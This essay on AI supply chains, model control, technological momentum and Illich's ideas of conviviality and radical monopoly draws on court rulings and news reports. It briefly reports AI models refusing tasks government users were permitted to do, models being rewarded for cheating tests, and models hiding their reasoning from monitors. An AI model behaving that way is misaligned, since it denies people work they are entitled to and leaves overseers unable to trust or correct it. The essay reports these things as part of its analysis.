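A plant that makes advanced chips is like Engels's cotton mill, but with far smaller tolerances. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months, and a mistake in an early step can ruin all the work that follows, so workers cannot improvise. Strict central coordination inside the plant is about as close to a technical requirement as anything in the AI supply chain.

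Advanced chip-making is concentrated in a few companies. TrendForce, a market research company, estimated that TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chip-making in the second quarter of 2025. ASML, a Dutch company, was the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies made chips at the most advanced level of the day, but by the 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to. The main reason is that a leading plant costs on the order of $20 billion, which a company can recover only by selling enormous numbers of chips. There is no physical barrier to a second or third company making these chips, but the cost makes a tenth very unlikely.

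Concentration of this kind makes a technology easier for governments to control. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This was a political choice that the chips themselves did not require, but it would have been much harder to enforce if fifty companies in thirty countries had been able to make them.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, though less so. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 large AI computing systems. Companies' share of the total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, mostly at the expense of governments and universities. The United States had about 75 per cent of the performance and China 15 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the data covered only about 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Still, public bodies owned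 most of the capacity in the data as recently as 2019, so private ownership can hardly be a technical necessity.

### Training a model

Training also needs tight coordination. Thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time, and each calculates a small change to the model's parameters. The system must combine these changes before the next step, or the copies of the model will diverge. Someone must also choose the model's size, the data and the training schedule in advance.

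As in the mill, this leaves open who decides. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, divided the decisions among working groups and in 2022 trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer. The chips need not be in one place either. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines that some 30 contributors lent from three continents. Each group of machines worked separately for about a hundred steps before the software averaged the results, which greatly reduced the data traffic between groups.

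Neither project produced a model close to the most capable of its time. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. INTELLECT-1 had about 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so it took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations. Some laws and proposals single out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 1,700 times as many. The two projects show that committees and scattered volunteers can train a model. It is uncertain whether such groups could keep up with a rich company, but that depends more on resources than on central authority.

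It is less clear than it seemed how rich a company must be to build a leading AI model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. He also reported that better algorithms, rather than more computing, had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years.

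Performing 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. This is far beyond the means of a university department, but many governments and large companies could afford it.

The figures also affect regulation. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026 and expects this to cover more of its own models. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN concluded in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that international agreements could no longer rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that because Anthropic's statement covers only "most" models,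 the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

So compute is less of a bottleneck for a single training run than the hardware figures suggest, but catching up may still be hard. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers use a great deal of it on the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If they keep those algorithms secret, a few companies would stay ahead through their knowledge as well as their hardware, though again the work itself would not require their lead.

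### Hosting and using it

Once a model exists, running it requires very little central authority. Ten companies could run identical copies without consulting each other, as already happens with open-weight models. A hosted model has a single point of control because its developer keeps the weights private. Developers have commercial reasons for this and some safety reasons, since a company that runs the model itself can watch for misuse and cut off abusers.

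In Winner's example, the atom bomb would work without a strict chain of command, but it needs one because of what would happen if anyone could use it. By the same reasoning, safety might justify central control of an AI model that could help a novice kill thousands of people. But the argument applies only to models with such abilities, and it doesn't settle who should control them, which could be a public regulator, for instance, or a company supervised by one.

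Using an AI model requires less authority than any other part of the system. One person can ask a model a question without coordinating with anyone. Employers may choose to add rules for office use, but the model works without them.

### How a supplier alters or retires a model

A supplier that hosts a model keeps control of it after customers have come to rely on it. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it under the same name in April 2025. The updated model flattered users excessively, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. Users took no part in either decision, and most could only notice that the answers had changed.

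In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model again on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

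After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still reach it through the API, so OpenAI evidently had a working copy and machines to run it on. The case for retiring a model is economic, because keeping it available ties up expensive chips even when few people use it, and each old model also needs maintenance and testing. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives much the same reason, that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Anthropic also promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which shows that a supplier can stop offering a model without destroying it.

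A supplier could, at some expense, offer an old model for longer, or sell copies to users who want one. The August reversal shows that users have some influence when enough of them complain. But that influence depended entirely on OpenAI's willingness to listen, and in February the company went ahead and withdrew the model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the American military tested how much control a supplier keeps over a model that does not run on its own computers. Since March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In the autumn the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and the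 mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and a few days later the Department of War formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had acted under two statutes.

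The federal court for the Northern District of California ruled first. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains what a supplier can and cannot do. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could do this. Once the Department or its contractor has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down that copy, or see what anyone asks it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving.

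The ban on the two uses existed only in the contract. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful requests as they arrive and sometimes block them. Some versions of Claude therefore run under Anthropic's live control and others run without it, which is good evidence that such control is optional.

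The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It also held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its function. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. One case involved staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were using the commercial version. According to the California order, Anthropic worked with the agency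 to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice.

Anthropic's main defence was that it had no remote off-switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports the majority's answer that the Department could not keep using models "trapped in amber". The Department would want newer versions, and Anthropic would shape each one through training. The majority accepted that the company meant well, but read the law as applying to a supplier's actions regardless of motive.

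This is the best argument for a technical source of authority. A buyer depends on whoever trains the next model, wherever the copies run, and testing can miss a disposition that appears only in unusual circumstances. But it follows only that somebody must train the model. The Department could buy from another company, as Hegseth told Anthropic it would, or keep an older version while it looked for one. It might also pay for a model of its own. The developer decides what to train into a model and on what terms to sell it.

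The two sides disagreed mainly about who should make those decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeal, argued that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument had some merit, since Michael stated that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits if the Department telephoned for permission in real time. A supplier with that role would have been part of the chain of command, though only because of a contract.

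Judge Henderson dissented, and Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the statute covered deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panels that sided with the executive.

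In the meantime, the government's own administrators switched Claude off. According to the California order, the General Services Administration announced on 27 February, the day of the President's instruction, that its shared AI platform would suspend all Anthropic models at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and several other agencies did the same within days. Officials could act that fast because staff reached the model through a few central platforms and networks, an arrangement the agencies had chosen themselves.

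## How technological systems gain momentum

In February 2026 several American agencies stopped using Claude within days, but they gave up only one company's models. Halting or redirecting a whole technological system is much harder, and writers on technology disagree about why. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that modern methods develop by a logic of their own, which people follow more than they direct. The American historian Thomas Hughes thought that people have real choices while a system is young, but that change becomes harder as more money, careers and organisations become tied to it. If Ellul was right, laws and protests will make little difference to the course of AI, whereas Hughes's account implies that they can make a large difference but that this will get harder the longer people wait.

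### Ellul's account of technique

Ellul used "technique" to mean the whole stock of methods that people have worked out rationally and judge by their efficiency, rather than a craftsperson's skill. These methods include accounting and propaganda as well as machinery. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he contrasted technique with the tool. Someone using a plough or a plane has to respect the soil or the wood in order to master it, whereas someone working within modern technique has to meet the requirements of technique instead.

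Ellul thought the growth of technique leads to further growth. New methods combine with existing ones, so the possible combinations multiply. Ten methods make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, though most pairs are presumably useless. New methods also create problems that require further methods to solve. Ellul's example was the waste-disposal unit in a kitchen sink. It saves housework, but the waste pollutes rivers that supply drinking water. Engineers then need a way to add oxygen to the rivers, because the bacteria that break down the waste require it.

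Ellul granted that people take part in every step, but he thought it hardly mattered which people, because once the earlier discoveries exist, anyone with the right training can make the next one. The telephone is some evidence for this, since lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for one on the same day in 1876. Ellul concluded that technique "has become autonomous", a phrase the philosopher Andrew Feenberg quotes in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*.

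This account overlooks that efficiency depends on what people decide to count. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, retells the historian Louis Hunter's example of two steamboat designs, neither of which was the most efficient in general. Robert Fulton's steamboats on the Hudson had narrow, deep hulls and fuel-efficient low-pressure engines. When he took the design to the Mississippi, it lost out by 1818 to broad, shallow boats with high-pressure engines that burned more wood. Wood was cheap there, and the high-pressure engines were light enough to help the boats clear the sandbars and were not fouled by muddy water.

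Ellul also claimed that technical progress never reverses unless a whole society collapses. He applied this only to technique as a whole and accepted that a particular technique can stall. This qualification protects his claim from most counterexamples but leaves open whether people could halt AI.

### Winner's reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner drew on Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) but made claims that are easier to check. In the usual picture of tool use, a person picks an instrument for a purpose and judges the result by that purpose. Winner called the opposite case reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, a computer can score only the answers that pupils mark in pencil on a test sheet, so a school that wants good ratings has a reason to favour what can be tested that way.

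Winner described five ways in which this happens in large organisations:

- Firms control their markets, for instance by buying up suppliers or signing long contracts.
- They influence the politicians and agencies that are supposed to regulate them.
- Managers whose organisation has finished its original task look for a new one that suits its staff and equipment.
- Sellers use advertising to create wants that match what they can produce.
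- Managers announce a threat or a shortage that calls for their own organisation to expand.

Power companies did the last two at once when they advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

Such efforts often fail, even in Winner's own examples. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, trips to Mars and colonies among the asteroids. It got the shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. Winner also mentioned the American supersonic airliner, although Congress had stopped funding it in 1971.

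Winner usually wrote "the system" where the list above has firms and managers. He explained that he meant the whole aggregate, including people, and he denied that nobody was in control.

In Winner's last pattern, military planners on two continents can each justify expansion by pointing to the other's. AI developers and governments reason similarly when they say that a rival will build a dangerous model if they don't. The rival may well exist, so the argument is not necessarily a pretext, but the people who make it tend to gain when others accept it.

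### How electric power became hard to change

Hughes wanted to know how technological systems become hard to redirect. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he followed electricity supply in the United States, Britain and Germany through invention, transfer to new places, growth and finally momentum. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the book, he held that both social pressures and technical possibilities shaped the outcome.

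The first stage was invention. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Hughes said that Thomas Edison invented a whole lighting system as well as a light bulb. Edison's company opened a generating station in Pearl Street, New York, in 1882, with generators, underground mains and meters designed to work together. The system had few customers, so another design could still have replaced it fairly cheaply.

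As a system grows, one part often lags and holds up the rest. Hughes called this a reverse salient, a military term for a section of a front that is out of line with the rest. In Edison's system it was the distance that electricity could travel. A wire with resistance *R* carrying a current *I* wastes *I*²*R* as heat. Power is voltage times current, so ten times the voltage delivers the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the waste. Edison's direct current had to leave the station at about the low voltage that lamps could use, which limited it to roughly a mile. With alternating current, transformers could raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end.

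Edison lost his fight to keep alternating current from replacing his direct-current system. But utilities had already laid direct-current mains, and customers had bought direct-current motors, so engineers built converters that joined the old networks to the new ones. New York's utility kept supplying direct current to a few buildings until 2007.

Large networks also had an advantage in growth because they could achieve a higher load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Suppose that offices need 100 kilowatts for twelve hours a day and street lights need 100 kilowatts for the other twelve. Two separate companies would need 200 kilowatts of equipment between them, and half of it would always be idle. A single company could serve both groups with 100 kilowatts.

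In the early twentieth century, Chicago had a combined electricity system and cheap power. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, and its power was expensive. Hughes found that British engineers and equipment were just as good, and that the difference came from laws, beginning in 1882, that protected local governments' control over supply. Engineers complained that most of the boundaries they had to respect originated with the medieval church.

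London is good evidence against Ellul, since both cities had access to the same technology. He could reply that Britain eventually adopted the large system, but it did so only after Parliament set up a national board in 1926 to build a grid, more than forty years after the first electricity act.

Once a system is large, many people stand to lose if it changes. According to reading notes in Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, Hughes wrote in 1987 that mature systems acquire momentum but do not become autonomous, and that most of their "mass" is the organisations and people with an interest in them. Feenberg's *Momentum* adds that early technical choices shape an organisation's culture, so its members stop looking at alternatives. His example is power companies that stayed attached to huge central generators when small solar installations were already proving efficient.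 That attachment has since weakened in some places, such as Australia, where about a third of homes now have rooftop solar panels.

Hughes first used the idea of momentum in a study of the German chemical industry. By the end of the First World War, BASF had built up great expertise in making ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. Its engineers then applied the same skills to making methanol and later to making petrol from coal, much as the managers Winner describes look for a new mission.

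### Arthur's model of lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that customers can make a technology hard to displace without anyone planning it. He began with the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, everybody else joins it.

In his model, people choose one at a time, in random order, between technologies A and B. Each picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, perhaps because experience leads to better versions. Suppose people value their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If *a* people have chosen A and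 *b* have chosen B, the values are as follows.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| People who prefer B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

Someone who prefers B will choose A if 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, or when *a* − *b* is greater than 20. Until either technology has such a lead, everyone takes their favourite, and each choice moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually the lead reaches 21 in one direction. From then on everyone chooses the leader, so its lead keeps growing.

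If neither technology starts with a lead, this takes an average of 21², or 441, adopters, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If A starts with a lead of 10, its chance rises to 31 in 42, or about 74 per cent.

In the example, delay also raises the subsidy needed to bring back those who prefer B. When A leads by 21, slightly more than 0.1 per person is enough. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to exceed 8 per person. A may also be the worse technology in the long run, since B might have improved faster if more people had used it. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

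The model does not require a large system. Arthur's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is part of a machine that one person can own and operate alone. He called it inefficient and mentioned a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35 per cent faster. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak was poor, partly because August Dvorak had been involved in some of the tests. According to a critical survey on FindLaw, lock-in in this literature means being stuck with something inferior even though people know of a better option and could switch at modest cost; if switching is very expensive, it may be sensible not to switch.

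Lock-in does not always happen. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use run out, or if users' circumstances differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted until the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton.

Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies or can manipulate their prices, and that people never switch. These assumptions don't hold for AI models, because suppliers can cut prices to win early users and many customers use several models at once. Arthur's model fits shared standards better. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains when its neighbours use the same track gauge. Similarly, AI programmers gain from using CUDA, the software for NVIDIA's chips, because many others already write for it.

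### Money and electricity behind AI

Companies and investors have committed money to AI very quickly. In late November 2026, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). At 5 per cent interest, for example, those bonds would cost them more than $15 billion a year whether or not customers wanted the AI. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip company invests in a developer that spends the money on the company's chips. Trouble at one firm can then spread to the other. Shareholders have a growing stake too. Anthropic had sold about $81 billion of shares that month, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

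Such spending affects later decisions even when everyone remains free to stop. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and lasts five years. Ignoring interest, a company should build it only if it expects revenue of more than $3 billion a year. Once it is built, the company is better off running it as long as revenue exceeds $1 billion a year.

This effect wears off faster in AI than in older industries. Companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a hydroelectric dam can last a century. Investors who want AI to keep growing must therefore decide repeatedly to pay for it.

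Electricity demand is growing quickly as well. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours. Utilities that build power lines and plants to meet this demand will also lose money if it falls away.

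Power supply is also one of AI's reverse salients. The agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging were limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

Investors could also lose confidence. The Bank of England thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. A crash might stop new construction, but what already exists could stay in use. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, but trains continued to run on the lines the boom had paid for.

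### The dispute inside the laboratories

Some of the people closest to AI development want to slow it down. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen sources, described employees who no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Internal tests had shown that the models were hard to contain or control.

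One reason is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, which can also reward cheating. Another is that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, and others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

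In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Mills's sources were anonymous and the companies' statements were mostly about the future, but Anthropic had already made the decision to delay. This suggests that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure, though delaying a model is much easier than giving one up.

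Staff at the two companies also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It might not slow development much either, because a laboratory can use its strongest model for the research that leads to the next one. Using a model in this way is closer to Ellul's self-augmenting technique than the examples of the sink and the polluted river were, but managers still have to approve the computing time and could refuse.

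A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, which is a reason to want common limits. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead had warned in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. If these leaders mean what they say, slowing down is partly a coordination problem, like the one facing Arthur's drivers, none of whom can safely switch sides of the road alone.

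### Systems that people have halted or reversed

Governments have solved problems of this kind before. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right in a single night, even though voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955. The switch worked because the rule bound everyone at once, whereas offering a small payment to each driver who switched would only have caused accidents.

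Some governments have also shut down industries with a great deal of capital behind them. Germany got nearly a third of its electricity from nuclear power around 2000 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf but never started it, because voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out almost all production of ozone-depleting chemicals, which manufacturers had used in refrigerators and spray cans.

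In all these cases people had a substitute. Germans and Austrians got their electricity from other sources, and manufacturers found other chemicals for refrigerators. With AI, whether people would have one depends on what a government wants to stop. If it banned only the training of more powerful models, people could keep using the ones they had. Withdrawing existing models would be much harder, particularly open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

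Such cases support the view that "momentum" is just a name for decisions by identifiable people. In AI, these people include the directors who approve bond issues, the utility managers who plan power lines, the executives who authorise training and the legislators who could restrict it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observed that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences. For example, an executive who is sure that a rival will build a certain model has a reason to build it first, which may make the prediction come true.

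The objection goes too far if it implies that these people are as free as they were at the start. A cloud company's directors can cancel a half-finished data centre, but the company will still owe money to its bondholders.

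## When using a technology stops being optional

People lose the choice of whether to use a technology when, for instance, an employer insists on it or the alternatives disappear. A company that has borrowed billions for data centres needs customers, but its debts do not make AI compulsory in this sense. Illich thought that many industrial products do become compulsory, and that past a certain point they also defeat their own purpose. These two claims are separate, since a city can require every household to connect to the sewers and its people can be much healthier as a result.

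### Conditions for a convivial tool

In one paragraph of *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich set out what makes a tool convivial:

- Anybody can use it easily, as often or as seldom as they like.
- Users choose what to use it for and can express themselves through it.
- One person's use does not stop another from using it equally.
- Users need no certificate.
- Nobody has to use it just because it exists.

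The telephone network of the 1970s qualified as convivial in Illich's sense because anyone with a coin could call whomever they chose to do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no official could decide what they said. Most hand tools also qualify, although the law can restrict their use, as when only a licensed dentist may use a dentist's drill. Illich regarded such restrictions as abuses that don't change the nature of the tool, just as using a knife for murder doesn't change the nature of the knife.

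This defence works less well for the last condition. Whether people have to use a telephone depends on their employers, banks and doctors, so nobody could find out by examining the telephone. Illich wanted to judge tools by their structure rather than by anyone's intentions, but this condition concerns the society around the tool.

The philosopher Carl Mitcham (1991), in an essay also called *Tools for Conviviality*, questioned Illich's statement that conviviality does not depend on how advanced a tool is, since the rest of the book implies that traditional tools are more convivial than modern machines. He also thought Illich used "tool" too broadly. A drill and a school system can both restrict people, but they do so in different ways and need different kinds of analysis.

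A chatbot meets several of the conditions for a convivial tool. People can use it in ordinary language, without certification, for almost any purpose the supplier allows. But the same model can be convivial for someone planning a garden without being convivial for an employee who would lose her job if she refused to use it.

Illich was willing to keep some tools that fail his conditions. He accepted that trains must run on tracks and keep to a timetable, and that a convivial society might have some centralised production and even television. He cared about the balance between tools that serve people's own goals and tools that create the demands they satisfy.

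### Two watersheds

Illich thought large institutions pass two turning points, which he called watersheds. After the first, new knowledge solves a clear problem and people can measure the improvement. After the second, further growth does more harm than good, but the professionals in charge cite the earlier success as a reason to continue.

He dated the first watershed in medicine to about 1913, when a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. Simple things such as clean water, soap and insulin did much good. He dated the second to the mid-1950s. By then, he argued, doctors were causing new illnesses, including drug-resistant infections, and spending more and more to prolong the lives of very sick people. They had also taken over care that families used to give, so demand for medical services grew faster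 than doctors could meet it.

Illich later used the word "counterproductivity" for the way an institution can frustrate its own purpose. This is easily confused with the weaker claim that an institution's latest round of growth did more harm than good. Suppose a health service prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 10. It then expands, preventing 5 more deaths a year and causing 6 more. The expansion was a mistake and should be reversed, but closing the service would be foolish because it still prevents 89 more deaths a year than it causes.

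Life expectancy does not support Illich's date for when medicine became a major threat to health. In the United States, it was about 70 in 1955 and is about 79 now. Medicine accounts for only part of that gain, but the gain would have been unlikely if medicine had become a major threat to health. Illich could reply that he was also counting loneliness, dependence and drawn-out deaths, but he wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding these up. If so, nobody can show that they outweigh the extra years.

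### How fast a car really goes

Illich (1973) tried to quantify counterproductivity in transport. In *Energy and Equity*, he estimated that the typical American man devoted more than 1,600 hours a year to his car and travelled 7,500 miles in it. That is about 4.7 miles per hour, not much faster than walking.

The 1,600 hours include driving, waiting in traffic and parking, as well as the hours the man works to pay for the car, fuel, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. Illich left out time spent in hospitals, traffic courts and garages. Counting that time would have lowered the speed further.

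Illich's division is correct, and 1,600 hours is about 27 per cent of a year's waking hours, close to the 28 per cent he gives. But he cites no source for the 1,600 hours, and the figure looks too high. At an average of 25 miles per hour, driving 7,500 miles takes 300 hours, which leaves 1,300 hours for parking and earning the money to pay for the car. American workers earned roughly $4 an hour in 1973, so 1,300 hours of work would have brought in $5,200, more than the average American income of nearly $5,000 that he mentions in the same essay. Even allowing for parking and income tax, few drivers can have spent that much on a car every year.

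His method is better than his figure. If a car averages *v* miles per hour, costs *c* dollars per mile and belongs to someone who takes home *w* dollars an hour, each mile takes 1/*v* hours to drive and *c*/*w* hours to earn. The effective speed is therefore

1 ÷ (1/*v* + *c*/*w*).

Suppose that the car averages 25 miles per hour and costs 15 cents a mile, a plausible figure for the time.

| Take-home pay per hour | Hours to drive 100 miles | Hours to earn the cost | Effective speed |
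|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | 7.5 | 8.7 mph |
| $4 | 4 | 3.75 | 12.9 mph |
| $20 | 4 | 0.75 | 21.1 mph |

A cyclist who averages 12 miles per hour at almost no cost would beat the driver on $2 an hour and nearly match the driver on $4. A faster car would give the driver on $4 only a limited benefit, because the effective speed could never exceed *w*/*c*, or about 27 miles per hour, even if the journey took no time. These figures support Illich's view that speed favours people who earn more per hour, but not his claim that most drivers might as well walk.

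The method also ignores much of what a car is good for, such as carrying a family, a week's shopping or someone who cannot walk far, so it understates the car's value. But it can overstate that value too, because it counts every mile as a benefit. Illich argued that cars create distance, because shops, clinics and jobs move further apart once most people can drive. If a shop moves from one mile away to five, its customers travel more miles for the same groceries. A better measure would be how many useful places a person can reach for an hour of total effort.

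### Radical monopoly

Once the shop has moved, people who would rather walk have lost something even if they never wanted a car. Illich called this a radical monopoly. It differs from an ordinary monopoly, in which one company controls the supply of a product. In Illich's example, if Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, thirsty people could still drink water. The monopoly would become radical only if they could not quench their thirst without a Coke.

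Many competing companies can therefore share a radical monopoly. In Los Angeles people could choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet, but Illich thought they could hardly get around on foot or by bicycle. Breaking up a car company would not have helped them. Safer cars and better roads might even have made things worse for pedestrians by encouraging more people to drive. Radical monopoly also differs from the lock-in Arthur described, in which one technology beats another, because a radical monopoly leaves people unable to manage without either.

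Illich described two stages. First, people rearrange society to suit those who already have a product. Then everyone else has to obtain at least a minimum amount of it. His simplest example was shoes. Many people in Latin America walked perfectly well barefoot or in sandals made by local artisans. Then schools, employers and public offices in some countries began to turn away anyone without shoes. Illich thought this happened because officials took bare feet as a sign of indifference to progress, not because shoemakers had conspired.

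Building rules can have a similar effect. According to Illich, owners had built, or taken full responsibility for building, 32 per cent of the one-family homes in Massachusetts in 1945. By 1970 the share had fallen to 11 per cent, although tools and materials had improved. He blamed building codes, mortgage rules, unions and the market. Some people may also have stopped building because they had become richer and preferred to pay a builder, but his figures don't show how many did so.

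Several writers have applied the idea to computing. In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, Quinton and Stefani argue that digital technology has a radical monopoly over handling information, because people now have to use it for almost any such task, and other vital infrastructure depends on it. The claim is plausible for banks and airlines but too sweeping as a general one, since many people still keep paper diaries.

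*Normativity and Productivism* (Seron and Fynes, 2026) discusses a narrower case, AI that translates sign language. Seron and Fynes fear that institutions will use it in place of human interpreters and then feel no need to teach or learn sign language. They argue for this concern but give no data on how often it happens. Their example shows why it matters whether interpreters remain available. A deaf patient who can choose between an app and an interpreter has gained an option, but if the hospital dismisses its interpreters because it has the app, she has to rely on the app despite its mistakes.

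### Employers who require AI

Some employers already require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees he expected all of them to use it. The company would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Two months later Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, a Microsoft executive, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional".

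Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had given his engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants. He then fired some who had no good reason for not doing so.

The engineers he fired could presumably still write software, just as people without shoes could still walk. They lost access only to a particular job. Rules at three technology companies do not amount to a radical monopoly, because a programmer who dislikes AI can look for work elsewhere. Those three cases are also weak evidence of how common such rules are in hospitals, schools or shops. If most employers adopted the same rule, however, a programmer who refused to use AI would have few places left to work, even with a dozen competing models to choose from.

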